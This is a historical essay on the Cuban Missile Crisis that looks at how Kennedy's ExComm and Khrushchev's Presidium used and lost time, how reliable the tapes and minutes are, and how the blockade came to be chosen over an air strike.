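# The Cuban Missile Crisis as a model for deciding under time pressure when the stakes are catastrophic

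## What happened in October 1962, and how we know

The Cuban Missile Crisis was a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union in October 1962 over nuclear missiles that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had secretly shipped to Cuba. President John F. Kennedy learned of the missiles on 16 October and announced a naval blockade on 22 October, and on 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove them. These are the "thirteen days" of popular accounts. Historians broadly agree that the world has never come closer to nuclear war.

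### What Khrushchev sent, and why

Khrushchev returned from a trip to Bulgaria in May 1962 with the idea of putting missiles in Cuba, and the Presidium, the ruling committee of the Soviet Communist Party, approved it. According to the historian William Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, the core of the planned deployment was 36 medium-range ballistic missiles, which could reach Washington and Dallas, and 24 intermediate-range missiles with more than twice the range. The intermediate-range missiles were still at sea when the blockade began, and Khrushchev called them back. About 43,000 Soviet personnel did arrive, along with roughly a hundred warheads for tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons meant for use against forces in a battle, in this case an American landing. US planes photographed launchers for these weapons, but the US government did not learn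 about the warheads until 1992. Morgan counts 164 nuclear warheads of all types, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Cuban Missile Crisis* gives 158. The difference matches the six warheads Morgan lists for coastal-defence missiles.

Khrushchev's reasons for sending the missiles are still disputed. Morgan considers five motives and ranks two highest: protecting Cuba from an American invasion, and narrowing the gap in missiles that could hit the other side's homeland. The fear of invasion was reasonable. In April 1961 a CIA-backed force of Cuban exiles had landed at the Bay of Pigs, and the agency then ran Operation Mongoose, a secret campaign of sabotage and assassination plots against Fidel Castro's government. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 60* (1962), a translation of notes from the Presidium's first crisis meeting, records Khrushchev telling his colleagues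 that he had wanted to "intimidate and restrain" the Americans over Cuba. But he had reasons to call his aim defensive once the secret was out, and Morgan points out that conventional weapons and troops, openly announced, might have protected Cuba at much less risk. Khrushchev also needed a success after setbacks at home and over Berlin, and he resented the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey. The fifth possible motive was to gain something to trade for Berlin. Kennedy thought this likely at the time, but few historians now do.

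The Jupiters were US intermediate-range nuclear missiles, 30 of them in Italy and 15 in Turkey. Washington had sent them to reassure its allies after the Soviet Union launched its Sputnik satellites in 1957, and by 1962 they were obsolete and easy to hit. By coincidence, Turkish crews took over the first launch site on 22 October 1962, the day of Kennedy's blockade speech. As part of the settlement, the United States secretly agreed to remove the Jupiters from Turkey.

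The United States was far ahead in weapons for an all-out war. Most of the figures below come from Robert Norris's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), which reconstructs what each side had ready. The Soviet first-strike figure and the low estimate of Soviet missiles come from Barton Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
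| All nuclear weapons | about 26,400 | about 3,300 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missiles | 182 ready at the peak, on 3 November | about 42, perhaps only 20 |
| Warheads on submarine-launched ballistic missiles | 112 | none |
| Weapons available for a first large strike on the other side | 3,000 to 3,500 | about 250 |

Morgan estimates that the missiles in Cuba would have doubled or tripled the number of Soviet missile warheads that could reach the United States. Yet according to Bernstein, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and Kennedy agreed that the missiles did not realistically add to the military threat. Both claims can be true, because even the enlarged Soviet force would have been small next to the American arsenal. Kennedy was bothered instead by having publicly warned against such missiles in September. "Last month I should have said we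 don't care," he told his advisers on 16 October. Even so, a single one-megaton warhead on an American city would have killed hundreds of thousands of people, by Norris's estimate.

### The two groups

Kennedy handled the crisis with advisers he picked himself. He formally established them as the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm, on 22 October, six days after they began meeting. The founding order, the JFK Library's *National Security Action Memorandum 196* (1962), made him chairman and scheduled a meeting for ten o'clock every morning. Besides McNamara and Bundy, the main members were Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon, General Maxwell Taylor of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, CIA director John McCone, the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, and Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow. Vice President Lyndon Johnson and Attorney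 General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, were also members.

The Presidium, which Khrushchev chaired, was a standing body with formal authority over Soviet policy. Its other full members during the crisis included Leonid Brezhnev, Frol Kozlov, Alexei Kosygin, Mikhail Suslov and Anastas Mikoyan. Mikoyan was the only one who, in May, had openly opposed sending the missiles. Defence Minister Rodion Malinovsky and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko came to several sessions. Khrushchev dictated his letters to Kennedy in front of the group, and his colleagues approved them.

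### From the photographs to the broadcast

- 14 October: A U-2, an American high-altitude spy plane, photographs missile sites near San Cristóbal in western Cuba.
- 15 October: Analysts recognise medium-range missiles in the pictures.
- 16 October: Bundy tells Kennedy, who is still in his pyjamas. The advisers meet twice, and Kennedy leans towards an air strike.
- 17 October: Kennedy goes campaigning in New England as planned. The advisers carry on without him.
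- 18 October: Kennedy receives Gromyko and does not let on that he knows about the missiles.
- 19 October: Kennedy leaves on another campaign trip while the advisers hold informal meetings.
- 20 October: Back in Washington, Kennedy in effect chooses a blockade.
- 21 October: General Walter Sweeney, who would command an air strike, tells Kennedy that it would probably miss some of the missiles.
- 22 October: Kennedy reveals the missiles on television and announces a "quarantine", his government's name for the naval blockade of weapons shipments. In Moscow the Presidium, which began its session before the speech, discusses what to do if the Americans invade.
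- 23 October: The Presidium orders ships still far from Cuba to turn back, but lets the *Aleksandrovsk*, which is carrying 68 warheads, run for the nearest Cuban port.
- 24 October: The quarantine takes effect at 10 a.m.
- 25 October: Khrushchev tells the Presidium that he is ready to dismantle the missiles if Kennedy promises to leave Cuba alone.
- 26 October: Khrushchev offers Kennedy roughly that trade in a long, rambling letter.
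- 27 October: Khrushchev dictates a second letter, at the session in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962), and this one also demands the removal of American missiles from Turkey. A Soviet crew shoots down a U-2 over Cuba and kills its pilot, the US Navy forces the nuclear-armed submarine B-59 to the surface, and in the evening Robert Kennedy makes a private offer to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.
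- 28 October: The Presidium accepts, and Moscow announces by radio that the missiles will go home.

The two governments then argued for weeks about Soviet bombers still on the island. Kennedy lifted the blockade on 20 November, and the Miller Center's *JFK and the Cuban Missile Crisis* treats that date as the end of the period of tension.

### Tapes, minutes and memoirs

For a quarter of a century, most people knew the story of the crisis through people close to Kennedy. Sorensen and the historian Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, both published admiring accounts in 1965. In *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy (1969) portrayed himself as a voice of restraint. Sorensen edited the book, which was published after Robert Kennedy's assassination. At a conference in Moscow in 1989, Sorensen admitted that he had cut an explicit reference to the Jupiter bargain from the manuscript, as Thomas Blanton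 reports in his introduction to a Cold War International History Project bulletin.

Secret tape recordings discredited this version. President Kennedy had installed a recorder for meetings in the Cabinet Room and controlled it himself, and in late 1996 his presidential library released 17 hours of ExComm recordings. Sheldon Stern, the library's historian, had listened to them about fifteen years earlier. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, he says the first meeting shook his trust in *Thirteen Days*. Robert Kennedy wrote in the book that he had supported a blockade, but on the recording of 16 October he argues that bombing the missile sites would be too weak a response and pushes for a full invasion. The historian Matthew Hayes has defended him as making sure every alternative got a hearing. Stern listened to the tape again and replied, in History News Network's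 *The Cuban Missile Crisis and the Trollope Ploy Myth*, that Robert Kennedy scoffs at anything short of invasion. Minutes later on the tape, Robert Kennedy raises the idea of staging an incident as a pretext for war.

The evidence doesn't quite support Stern's conclusion that Robert Kennedy was a hawk throughout the crisis. McNamara's signed notes of a meeting on 21 October, which Blanton quotes, record Kennedy opposing an air strike because it would resemble Pearl Harbor and could lead to general nuclear war. But on 25 October Kennedy suggested, on tape, that it might be better to bomb the missile sites than to confront ships at sea.

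The tapes also have gaps, some of them at important moments. In the first five days Kennedy recorded only three meetings, two on 16 October and one on 18 October. He chose the blockade on 20 October in the White House residence, out of reporters' sight and away from the recording machine. No tape exists of the small meeting on the evening of 27 October that settled the Jupiter offer. Stern calls the recordings a uniquely objective source, which seems fair so long as one remembers that Kennedy knew he was being recorded.

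Minutes exist for some of the untaped meetings. In *Minutes of History*, the sociologist David Gibson (2022) tested how far such documents can be trusted. He took four National Security Council meetings for which both a recording and written minutes survive, two of them from the missile crisis. He transcribed the audio word for word and matched each line of the minutes to what people had said. Bromley Smith, who took the official minutes, wrote about 25 words for every 100 on the tape. Bundy and McCone, who sometimes made their own record, wrote about six and eight words per 100, respectively.

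Some of the cuts make the ExComm look more united and more decisive in the minutes than it was on the recordings. On 25 October the group argued about whether to stop the *Völkerfreundschaft*, an East German passenger ship with some 1,500 people aboard. Sorensen, Dillon and Bundy all gave reasons for stopping it, and Kennedy himself could see the point. Smith left out all of these arguments. He also wrote that the president "decided" to let the ship through, although on the tape Kennedy is only restating his brother's plan to think it over. In their records of the meeting two days earlier, Bundy and McCone both omitted Kennedy's admission, which he wanted off the record, that a blockade would not remove the missiles already in Cuba.

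Gibson applies this to his own earlier work. He had argued that the advisers made the blockade acceptable by avoiding discussion of its worst risk, that the United States might later have to bomb the missiles once they were operational. The minutes of 20 October fit his argument, but he concedes that minutes cannot prove that something was left unsaid.

Written notes are probably the closest thing historians will get to a recording of the Presidium's discussions. Vladimir Malin, a senior party official, took them in fragments, often without a speaker's name. On 25 October a colleague, Aleksei Serov, also took notes, and neither man recorded everything Khrushchev proposed. In Malin's version, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 61* (1962), Khrushchev proposes to dismantle the missiles in return for a promise about Cuba and to let UN inspectors check. Serov's version, the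 Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol No. 61* (1962), omits the inspectors but includes some of Khrushchev's reasoning (if we fire, they will also fire), his thought of withdrawing one type of missile and leaving the others, and a coarse joke about how frightened Kennedy must be, which someone crossed out.

Malin's notes are so thin that a historian's account depends heavily on other sources. Aleksandr Fursenko, in *Night session of the presidium of the Central Committee, 22-23 October 1962*, credits Mikoyan with calming Khrushchev that night and discrediting a forceful Malinovsky. Malin listed Mikoyan among the speakers but recorded no remark by him, and he described Malinovsky as advising delay to avoid giving the Americans grounds for using nuclear weapons. Fursenko may well be right, but his account has to rest on evidence other than Malin's notes.

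Western historians could read almost none of the Soviet material before the late 1980s. At a series of conferences that began in 1987, surviving officials discussed the crisis with declassified documents in front of them. Only Americans took part at first, and Soviets and Cubans joined later. In Havana in 1992 the Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov mentioned the tactical nuclear weapons in passing, and McNamara interrupted the interpreter to make sure he had heard correctly. Castro opened some of his own files, including a long secret speech about the crisis from 1968. Fursenko and Timothy Naftali drew on Malin's notes for a book in 1997, and the notes were published in Russian in 2003. The archives of the KGB, Soviet military intelligence and the General Staff were still almost entirely closed when Blanton surveyed them in 2012. The American record also has gaps. In 1974 the Joint Chiefs of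 Staff ordered the destruction of the tapes of their meetings, and only 31 pages of notes survive from the crisis period.

The crisis became the standard case for studying how a small group decides when the stakes are catastrophic, in large part because few decisions this important are so well documented. Political scientists had adopted it even before the public knew about the tapes, largely through Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), which used it to compare models of how governments make choices. People who worry about AI expect that a few leaders of governments and companies may have to decide within days, on partial information, about systems they do not fully control and with no way to undo a mistake. They cite the crisis because it is a well-documented case of leaders in a similar position. But it has a poor record as a guide to later decisions. Blanton calls it the most-cited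 and most mis-cited analogy in American policymaking, and his examples run from the "calibrated" escalation of the Vietnam War to the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

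## How both sides gained time, and what delay cost

Kennedy took six days to announce a response to the missiles, and Khrushchev took a little under six more to agree to remove them. Both men could have moved faster, and some of their advisers wanted them to. Their approach is now often called pacing, which means deliberately controlling when to decide and how fast each step follows the last. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ask the Experts* (2022), a collection of short comments, the former US homeland security official Juliette Kayyem attributes Kennedy's success to buying time and says that he set the pace, though that description fits some days of the crisis much better than others.

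### Where the deadlines came from

The most important deadline was the day the missiles would be ready to fire. On the evening of 16 October, Marshall Carter, the CIA's deputy director, told Kennedy that the sites in the photographs could be fully operational within two weeks, and that one missile might be ready much sooner. Naftali and Zelikow transcribe the exchange from the tape in *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. The political scientist Alexander George's chapter in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (George, Hall and Simons) gives a shorter estimate of about ten days.

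McNamara had already asked the group to treat that date as a deadline. In the JFK Library's transcript of the first meeting that morning, he asks them to agree that any air strike must come before the sites are operational, because after that nobody could promise to destroy the missiles before a crew launched them. Rusk doubted that this was the critical point, since firing any of the missiles would mean general nuclear war anyway, and Moscow would know that when deciding whether to fire. McNamara answered that Washington did not know how well Moscow could communicate with the sites or control the warheads. The Joint Chiefs met that afternoon, assumed that the Soviets would not start a nuclear war, and favoured attacking whether the missiles were operational or not. The date depended on the pace of construction in Cuba, but its importance was a matter of judgement, which the advisers did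 not settle that day.

The armed forces also needed time. By the evening McNamara could offer a strike on Saturday 20 October at the earliest, with 24 hours between the order and the attack. An invasion could follow about seven days after the bombing began. General Taylor wanted two or three more days of photography first and said there was "no hurry in our book". In the first week, military preparation gave Kennedy time to think. By the second weekend it put pressure on him to act, because the forces were nearly ready and the Chiefs wanted a date.

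Two outside pressures also limited the time available. A newspaper could break the story at any moment, and Rusk assumed on the first morning that the government would have to announce the discovery within the week. Ships kept sailing towards Cuba regardless of what anyone in Washington decided.

The leaders set the remaining deadlines themselves, and they could have set more. On the first evening Edwin Martin, the State Department's head of Latin American affairs, outlined a secret message to Castro that would have given him 24 hours to start removing the Soviets. Rusk pointed out that Castro might use the warning to move anti-aircraft guns around the missiles. Kennedy had not yet decided what to do when the deadline passed, so sending the message would have given him only a day to decide.

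### The secret week

Kennedy protected his time to decide by keeping to his schedule, which Naftali, Zelikow and May (2001) say he did to hide the crisis from the press and the public. On 16 October he gave a formal lunch for the crown prince of Libya, the next day he campaigned in Connecticut, and on the morning of the 18th he held an awards ceremony and a Cabinet meeting.

Keeping the discovery secret limited what Washington could learn about it, because the Joint Chiefs opposed low-level photographic flights, which would alert the Soviets. Secrecy also meant that American allies knew nothing. Rusk warned on the first evening that a strike without notice could expose them to great danger and leave the United States isolated. He compared such a strike to the Suez affair of 1956, when Britain and France attacked Egypt without telling Washington.

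Dillon, the treasury secretary, made the best argument against using the time. On the morning of 16 October, he said that if the United States spent days issuing warnings and rallying allies, the Soviets would have to commit themselves publicly to retaliating. He thought a quick strike, with a statement that nothing more would follow, might give them a chance to back off. His objection applies only partly to the secret debate, because Moscow did not have to respond to a threat that had not yet been made. It applies more strongly to the week after Kennedy's speech.

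Many opinions changed during those days, though not everyone's. After lunch on Tuesday 16 October, Kennedy showed the photographs to Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, and said he supposed the alternatives were to bomb the missiles or find some other way to make them inoperable. Stevenson asked him to explore a peaceful solution first. According to Sorensen, quoted by George and colleagues, an air strike appealed to almost everyone at the start, and to Kennedy on both Tuesday and Wednesday. By Thursday, the president and many of his advisers were leaning towards a blockade, according to History News Network's account of the recordings.

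McNamara was the first to change position. On Tuesday morning he set out the requirements for a large air attack, but by that evening he was describing a blockade with open surveillance as a middle course. He had already placed a limit on air strikes that morning, when he said he would strongly oppose bombing a site where he could see a warhead and a launcher able to fire it.

Robert Kennedy took much longer to accept a blockade. On October 18 he asked, with some scorn, whether a blockade had ever brought anybody down. The next day, at a meeting his brother did not record, he said it would be better for their children and grandchildren to face the Soviet threat now and eliminate it. According to History News Network, his doubts persisted even after the blockade speech.

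General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, did not change his mind. In Kennedy's tape of his 19 October meeting with the Joint Chiefs, the source for *LeMay and Kennedy Argue Over Cuban Missile Crisis*, LeMay calls a blockade too weak and says that refusing to invade would encourage the Soviets to move on Berlin. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who advised Kennedy that week, still believed in 1969 that bombing the missile sites had been the only effective method. Although the extra days did not produce agreement, they mattered because the president and the secretary of defense were among those who changed their minds.

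### The Presidium waits for a speech

Khrushchev had much less warning. At about seven in the evening Moscow time on 22 October, his staff telephoned the members of the Presidium to summon them to the Kremlin. According to Fursenko, Mikoyan asked why, and Kozlov told him that Kennedy was expected to make an important announcement about Cuba. The session began at ten, four hours before Kennedy spoke on air.

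According to notes published by the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Malinovsky, the defence minister, began by saying that the Americans were not about to launch a lightning attack and that the speech looked like an election stunt. He thought that if they did announce an invasion, they would need another 24 hours to get ready. Khrushchev agreed, but said that the Americans might attack, the Soviet forces would respond, and the fighting could grow into a large-scale war.

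He then went through what might happen and what he might do. Kennedy might declare a blockade, or do nothing. Moscow could announce on the radio that it already had a defence treaty with Cuba. If the Americans attacked, the Cubans could claim that all the equipment was theirs and say that they would respond. Moscow could also hold back the strategic missiles, which could reach the United States, and use the tactical nuclear weapons.

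The group began to turn this into instructions for General Issa Pliev, the Soviet commander in Cuba. He was to bring his troops to combat readiness. At first no one was to use nuclear weapons. If the Americans made an airborne landing, his forces would use the tactical weapons, but not the strategic ones without orders from Moscow. The translator added this "not" to Malin's fragmentary notes, but the sense seems clear because the same entry excludes the missiles under Major-General Igor Statsenko, who commanded the strategic regiments.

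According to the notes, the Presidium concluded at this point that an attack on Cuba was being prepared. Malinovsky advised waiting until 1:00 a.m., since otherwise they would give the Americans grounds for using nuclear weapons. His is the last remark in the notes before the text of Kennedy's speech arrived. The US government delivered the text at roughly 1:00 a.m., about an hour before the broadcast.

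The wait Malinovsky asked for was at most three hours, but it was probably the most valuable short delay of the crisis. The Soviet leaders had been drafting nuclear instructions for an invasion they guessed was coming, and by the end of the wait they had the text of Kennedy's speech, which announced a blockade. Washington had sent it to them an hour before the rest of the world heard it. After reading it, they adjourned until ten in the morning instead of answering that night.

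When the Presidium met again, about 31 hours remained before the quarantine took effect. It drafted a public protest accusing the United States of preparing a third world war, but it also ordered ships in the Mediterranean to return to the Black Sea and arms shipments not yet close to Cuba to turn around. The members unanimously supported the recall and agreed not to announce the treaty with Cuba. Judging by the notes, someone, most likely Khrushchev, presented the recall as a postponement, since the weapons could be sent again later if necessary.

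The *Aleksandrovsk* and four other surface ships close to Cuba sailed on. The *Aleksandrovsk* carried 68 nuclear warheads, of which 24 were one-megaton weapons for intermediate-range missiles and 44 were smaller ones for tactical cruise missiles. It had been bound for Mariel, in western Cuba, but had orders to head for the nearest port and put in at La Isabela, which was much closer. The ships carrying the intermediate-range missiles had turned back, so the 24 one-megaton warheads, among the largest in the operation, arrived with nothing to launch them.

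The Wilson Center Digital Archive's editors say that the Kremlin moved quickly to reduce the risk of a confrontation, and at sea it largely did. But the Presidium also hurried nuclear warheads into Cuba before the Americans could stop them, and it kept four submarines in the area, each with a nuclear-capable torpedo. In one entry it has them hold on the approaches to the island, and in a later one it has them move ahead. Khrushchev and his colleagues held back where a collision was likely while hurrying anything that could still gain them something. By 25 October he was willing to give up more. In the archive's notes for that day, he orders home another ship with "special cargo" just before he raises the idea of dismantling the missiles.

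### A slow first move at sea

The quarantine was designed to be slow. Kennedy announced it at 7 p.m. on 22 October and it began at 10 a.m. on the 24th, giving Soviet captains 39 hours before an American warship could stop them. George argues that Kennedy preferred a blockade to an air strike because it let him postpone and personally control the risk of a major war. Unlike an air strike, a blockade let him begin the confrontation without using force and adjust his next step to what Khrushchev did. George also points out that, after a week of secret debate, the administration had not settled how a blockade would get rid of the missiles already in Cuba.

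The 39 hours gave Khrushchev time to turn the missile carriers around, though Kennedy did not know at first that he had done so. In *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the journalist and historian Dobbs (2008) used American and Soviet records to reconstruct where the ships were. He found that they had turned back more than 24 hours before the supposed showdown of 24 October, when Rusk is said to have remarked that the two sides were eyeball to eyeball and the other fellow had just blinked. Kennedy believed an interception was imminent when the ships were more than 500 miles apart.

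His information was out of date because the Navy's communications were backed up. "Emergency" messages were arriving four hours late, and messages one grade less urgent took six or seven hours. Leaders who left a day between steps could tolerate that delay. If Kennedy had tried to react to Soviet ship movements hour by hour, he would have been reacting to positions the ships had already left.

### The tanker *Bucharest*

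The first ship to test the blockade was an oil tanker, the *Bucharest*. According to McCone's note in the CIA's *Executive Committee Meeting 10/25/1962* (1962), a US destroyer hailed it at seven o'clock on 25 October, and the crew answered that they were taking petroleum to Havana. The destroyer let the tanker continue. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 25* (1962) adds that a US destroyer was following it.

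At the ExComm meeting that morning, Kennedy directed the Navy not to stop the *Bucharest* "for the present". According to the official record, published by the JFK Library, the reason was that a tanker without contraband was a desirable ship to let through. In the same order, he told the Defense Department to be ready to intercept a suitable Soviet-bloc ship in daylight on Friday.

Gibson (2012), in *Turn-Taking and Geopolitics in the Making of Decisions*, concluded from the ExComm recordings that Kennedy let the *Bucharest* through the blockade less from caution than from "unsustainable indecision", although his choice is usually taken as a model of restraint. Indecision could have had that result because the ship got closer to Havana while the ExComm talked, and after enough talk there would have been nothing left to decide.

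The official record gives both a reason and a plan, but this is only weak evidence against Gibson that President Kennedy had firmly made up his mind. In his minutes of the argument over the *Völkerfreundschaft* that same day, Bromley Smith recorded Kennedy's hesitation as a decision. The rules of the blockade are better evidence of caution. Robert Kennedy says in his memoir that his brother later asked officials to prepare to add petroleum to the embargo list, so oil was not yet on it.

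Perhaps both readings are partly right. Kennedy may have dithered over the tanker and then found good reasons for what was happening anyway. Either way, he still had the chance to enforce the blockade. At five that afternoon, McCone listed fifteen ships still on their way to Cuba, according to the National Security Council's *Summary Record of the Fifth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962). On the Friday, as planned, the Navy searched a freighter under Soviet charter, found no weapons and let it go. This first boarding came two days after the blockade began, on a ship that was unlikely to be carrying anything worth fighting over.

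### No reprisal on 27 October

The most difficult delay came after a Soviet crew shot down an American U-2 over Cuba on 27 October. By Robert Kennedy's account, the advisers were almost unanimous at first that the Air Force should destroy the anti-aircraft missile sites early the next morning. The president said he was worried less about the first step than about both sides escalating to the fourth and fifth. He asked for proof that the plane had not simply crashed, and for a review of what each possible response would lead to. Then he told the advisers that they would not attack the next day and would try again.

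American Diplomacy's *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) traces Robert Kennedy's heroic reputation to his own book, and he had every reason to make his brother look wise as well. Waiting was also easier than his account suggests. According to a timeline on the JFK The Last Speech website, which relies heavily on the historian Serhii Plokhy, darkness had ruled out an immediate reprisal, and the Joint Chiefs themselves rejected a small strike on the anti-aircraft sites. They wanted an all-out attack or nothing, because they thought some of the nuclear missiles were now operational and might be fired in response. President Kennedy therefore had no popular, limited reprisal ready to order that evening, though he still had to refuse the all-out attack.

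The mood in the room is also disputed. Robert Kennedy remembered sharp disagreements and people close to exhaustion, and Dobbs calls the session a case of "government by exhaustion". Bundy wrote in his preface to Bundy and Blight that even the most emphatic remarks stayed within the range of an even-tempered exchange. He was defending a meeting he had taken part in, but he had also spent a long time listening to the tapes while transcribing them for publication.

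That same evening the Kennedys pressed Khrushchev for a quick decision. Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin at 7:45 p.m. and told him that Washington needed a commitment to remove the missiles by the next day, and that if anyone fired on American planes again, the Americans would shoot back. In the book he insists that this was a statement of fact and not an ultimatum. George calls it an ultimatum, which seems the better word for a demand with a time limit and a threat. George also thinks nobody can know whether the president would have ordered an air strike if Khrushchev had let the deadline pass. The Kennedys chose Sunday themselves, partly because the Chiefs were recommending an attack on Monday; no event required an answer that day. Khrushchev's acceptance reached Washington about fourteen hours after the meeting.

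### Would a decision in 24 hours have been worse?

In *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy said he believed that if the American deliberations "had been publicized", and if the group had had to decide in 24 hours, its course would have been quite different and "filled with far greater risks". His lesson concerns privacy as well as time, though people often quote it loosely. He also thought that such time is available in most great crises.

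The president had said something similar in a television interview in December 1962, which the American Presidency Project has transcribed. He doubted that he and his advisers would have chosen as prudently if they had been forced to act in the first 24 hours. He also said that when he showed the evidence to members of Congress on 22 October, several of them suggested a different course from the blockade. He thought they would have come round to his view if they had spent the same five days on it. This is about as close to an experiment as the crisis offers, because a second group of politicians saw the same photographs with almost no time to think. But they were different people with different responsibilities, so their reaction proves little about what the ExComm would have done.

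The tapes give firmer evidence that a quick decision would very likely have been different, because they show the president, his brother and most of the others thinking mainly about force on 16 October. Someone even drafted a speech announcing an air strike. Belfer Center's *Fifty Years After Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) prints its opening, in which Kennedy was to tell Americans that the Air Force had already attacked the missiles with "conventional weapons only".

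Robert Kennedy's judgement that an early decision would have carried "far greater risks" is harder to test. A decision on Wednesday to bomb Cuba might not have led to an attack that day, since McNamara's timetable put the first well-prepared strike on Saturday. President Kennedy would have had about three days to change his mind, and he did change it during those days. But presidents find it harder to reconsider once they have given an order than while they are still asking for options. Dobbs thinks Khrushchev might have accepted the humiliation of an air strike, retaliated in Berlin, or lost control of officers in Cuba who had tactical nuclear weapons. The last possibility alone makes Robert Kennedy's judgement reasonable, though he could not have known about those warheads when he wrote it.

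Political scientists have tried to study time pressure more systematically by comparing 1962 with the summer of 1914. In *The 1914 Case*, Ole Holsti used content analysis, which codes statements in documents by fixed rules so that they can be compared, to study messages among the top policymakers of the European powers before the First World War. He wanted to test whether rising stress changed the flow of messages between these policymakers, their perception of time, and their view of the alternatives open to themselves, their allies and their enemies. He later extended the comparison to October 1962, including how much time pressure the leaders felt.

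Leaders in July 1914 had more reason to fear delay than Kennedy did in October 1962. Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to answer its ultimatum, and a week later Germany gave Russia 12. The general staffs were also working to mobilisation timetables, so every government feared what a day's delay would do to its army. Kennedy had an enormous lead in nuclear weapons and large conventional forces close to Cuba, so a day's delay did not threaten him with defeat.

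Two crises are weak evidence for a general rule about time, and they differ in other ways. Winter (2003), in *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises*, also used content analysis to compare them, but looked at perceived desire for power. In 1914, British and German newspapers and diplomatic papers exaggerated this motive in the other side and played it down in their own, which increased the sense of threat. The American and Soviet newspapers of 1962 showed a contrasting pattern. Time may have helped Kennedy and Khrushchev see each other more calmly, or they may have felt able to take their time because they already feared each other less than the governments of 1914 had.

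### What the delay cost

While Kennedy waited, the missiles became more dangerous. If the ten-day estimate was right, the deadline McNamara had worried about on 16 October passed on the 26th. On the morning of the 27th, McNamara reported that Soviet crews were working day and night on all the sites. According to the timeline on the JFK The Last Speech website, the American delay allowed the crews to finish several sites, which increased the threat.

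This undid McNamara's original plan. He had said on the first day that he would consider an air strike only if it came before the missiles were operational. Eleven days later the Joint Chiefs were recommending one against sites they believed were partly operational. President Kennedy had warned the ExComm on 26 October, by his brother's account, that after a bloody fight to reach the sites the invaders would find the missiles pointed at the United States, and that the Soviets might fire them as soon as the fighting began.

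Still, the early strike that Kennedy gave up was a worse option than its supporters realised. An attack on 20 October would have had a better chance of hitting the missiles before they were ready, but Kennedy would have ordered it without knowing how large the Soviet force in Cuba was. McNamara told him that day that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet technicians on the island, less than a fifth of the force that had actually arrived, and neither man knew about its tactical nuclear warheads.

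Delay also meant more days on which something could go wrong. American spy planes kept flying over Cuba, the Navy kept hunting submarines, and nuclear bombers stayed on alert. These operations ran on standing orders that neither leader could monitor in detail. One of the spy planes, a U-2, was shot down on the twelfth day.

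## How options were produced and how the choice narrowed

Near the end of the first meeting on 16 October, Kennedy told his advisers, "We're certainly going to do number one," meaning an air strike on the missile sites. He left open only whether to bomb more widely or to invade as well. Four days later he chose a blockade, which Taylor had mentioned on the 16th as something to add to the bombing. The advisers had time for this change because the crisis stayed secret for a week, and they spent much of that time writing plans and criticizing them.

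### The first day's list

Nearly every option the advisers later argued about came up on 16 October. The JFK Library's transcript of the morning meeting and Naftali and Zelikow's transcript of the evening one show who raised what:

- Doing nothing: Nobody recommended it. McNamara came closest when he said that the missiles did not change the strategic balance at all.
- Diplomacy: Rusk suggested going to the Organization of American States, consulting allies and alerting Khrushchev to how serious the crisis was. McNamara expected this to fail.
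- An approach to Castro: Rusk wanted the Canadian ambassador in Havana to tell Castro privately that Moscow was preparing to destroy or betray Cuba. Martin had a message outlined by the evening.
- Blockade: Taylor raised it in the morning as a way to keep out new missiles once the Air Force had destroyed the old ones. In the evening McNamara proposed it as an alternative to bombing.
- Limited strike: Rusk described a quick attack on the missile base, and Bundy argued for hitting only the missiles.
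- Wide strike: McNamara said that any strike must also hit airfields, aircraft and possible nuclear stores. He expected perhaps two or three thousand Cuban casualties. The Joint Chiefs agreed with him about the targets and said they would rather do nothing than bomb the missiles alone.
- Invasion: Rusk and McNamara both mentioned it, and Robert Kennedy made sure it went on the president's list.

The list looks more varied than the conversation was. Kennedy spent much of the evening numbering air strikes of different sizes, and Dillon had to remind him to include the anti-aircraft sites. Bundy noticed this after the president had left. He said that the choice between bombing only the missiles and bombing the airfields too was tactical and would not "overwhelmingly" change the world. He thought the world would change whether or not they took military action, and he wanted someone to describe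 each outcome.

### How the blockade became a plan

That evening McNamara proposed a course between diplomacy and force. The United States would watch Cuba openly, blockade further shipments of offensive weapons, and be ready to attack the Soviet Union if Cuba made any offensive move. The proposal got almost no response. Bundy asked, "Attack who?" McNamara answered him and then moved on to air strikes, as did everyone else. When the blockade came up again, it was once more an addition to bombing. McNamara said any limited strike would have to be followed by a blockade, and Robert Kennedy replied that the Navy would then have to sink Russian ships and submarines.

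After Kennedy left, with the recorder still running, McNamara tried again with Bundy, Ball (the under secretary of state) and a few others. He said he didn't think the missiles were primarily a military problem. The president had publicly promised to act against such weapons, so he had to act, and McNamara had put together "a little package that meets the action requirement". The Navy would search every ship and remove any weapons it found. Planes would watch the missile sites indefinitely. Washington would warn Khrushchev that any sign of a launch would bring a full nuclear strike on the Soviet Union.

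The others saw difficulties at once. Bundy asked whether the Navy would have to shoot at a ship that refused to stop. Ball wondered whether a blockade might involve the country more deeply than an attack, and McNamara admitted it might. Carter of the CIA said that to the American people "action" meant military action, though he also feared what would follow a surprise attack. "Now this alternative doesn't seem to be a very acceptable one," McNamara said. "But wait until you work on the others."

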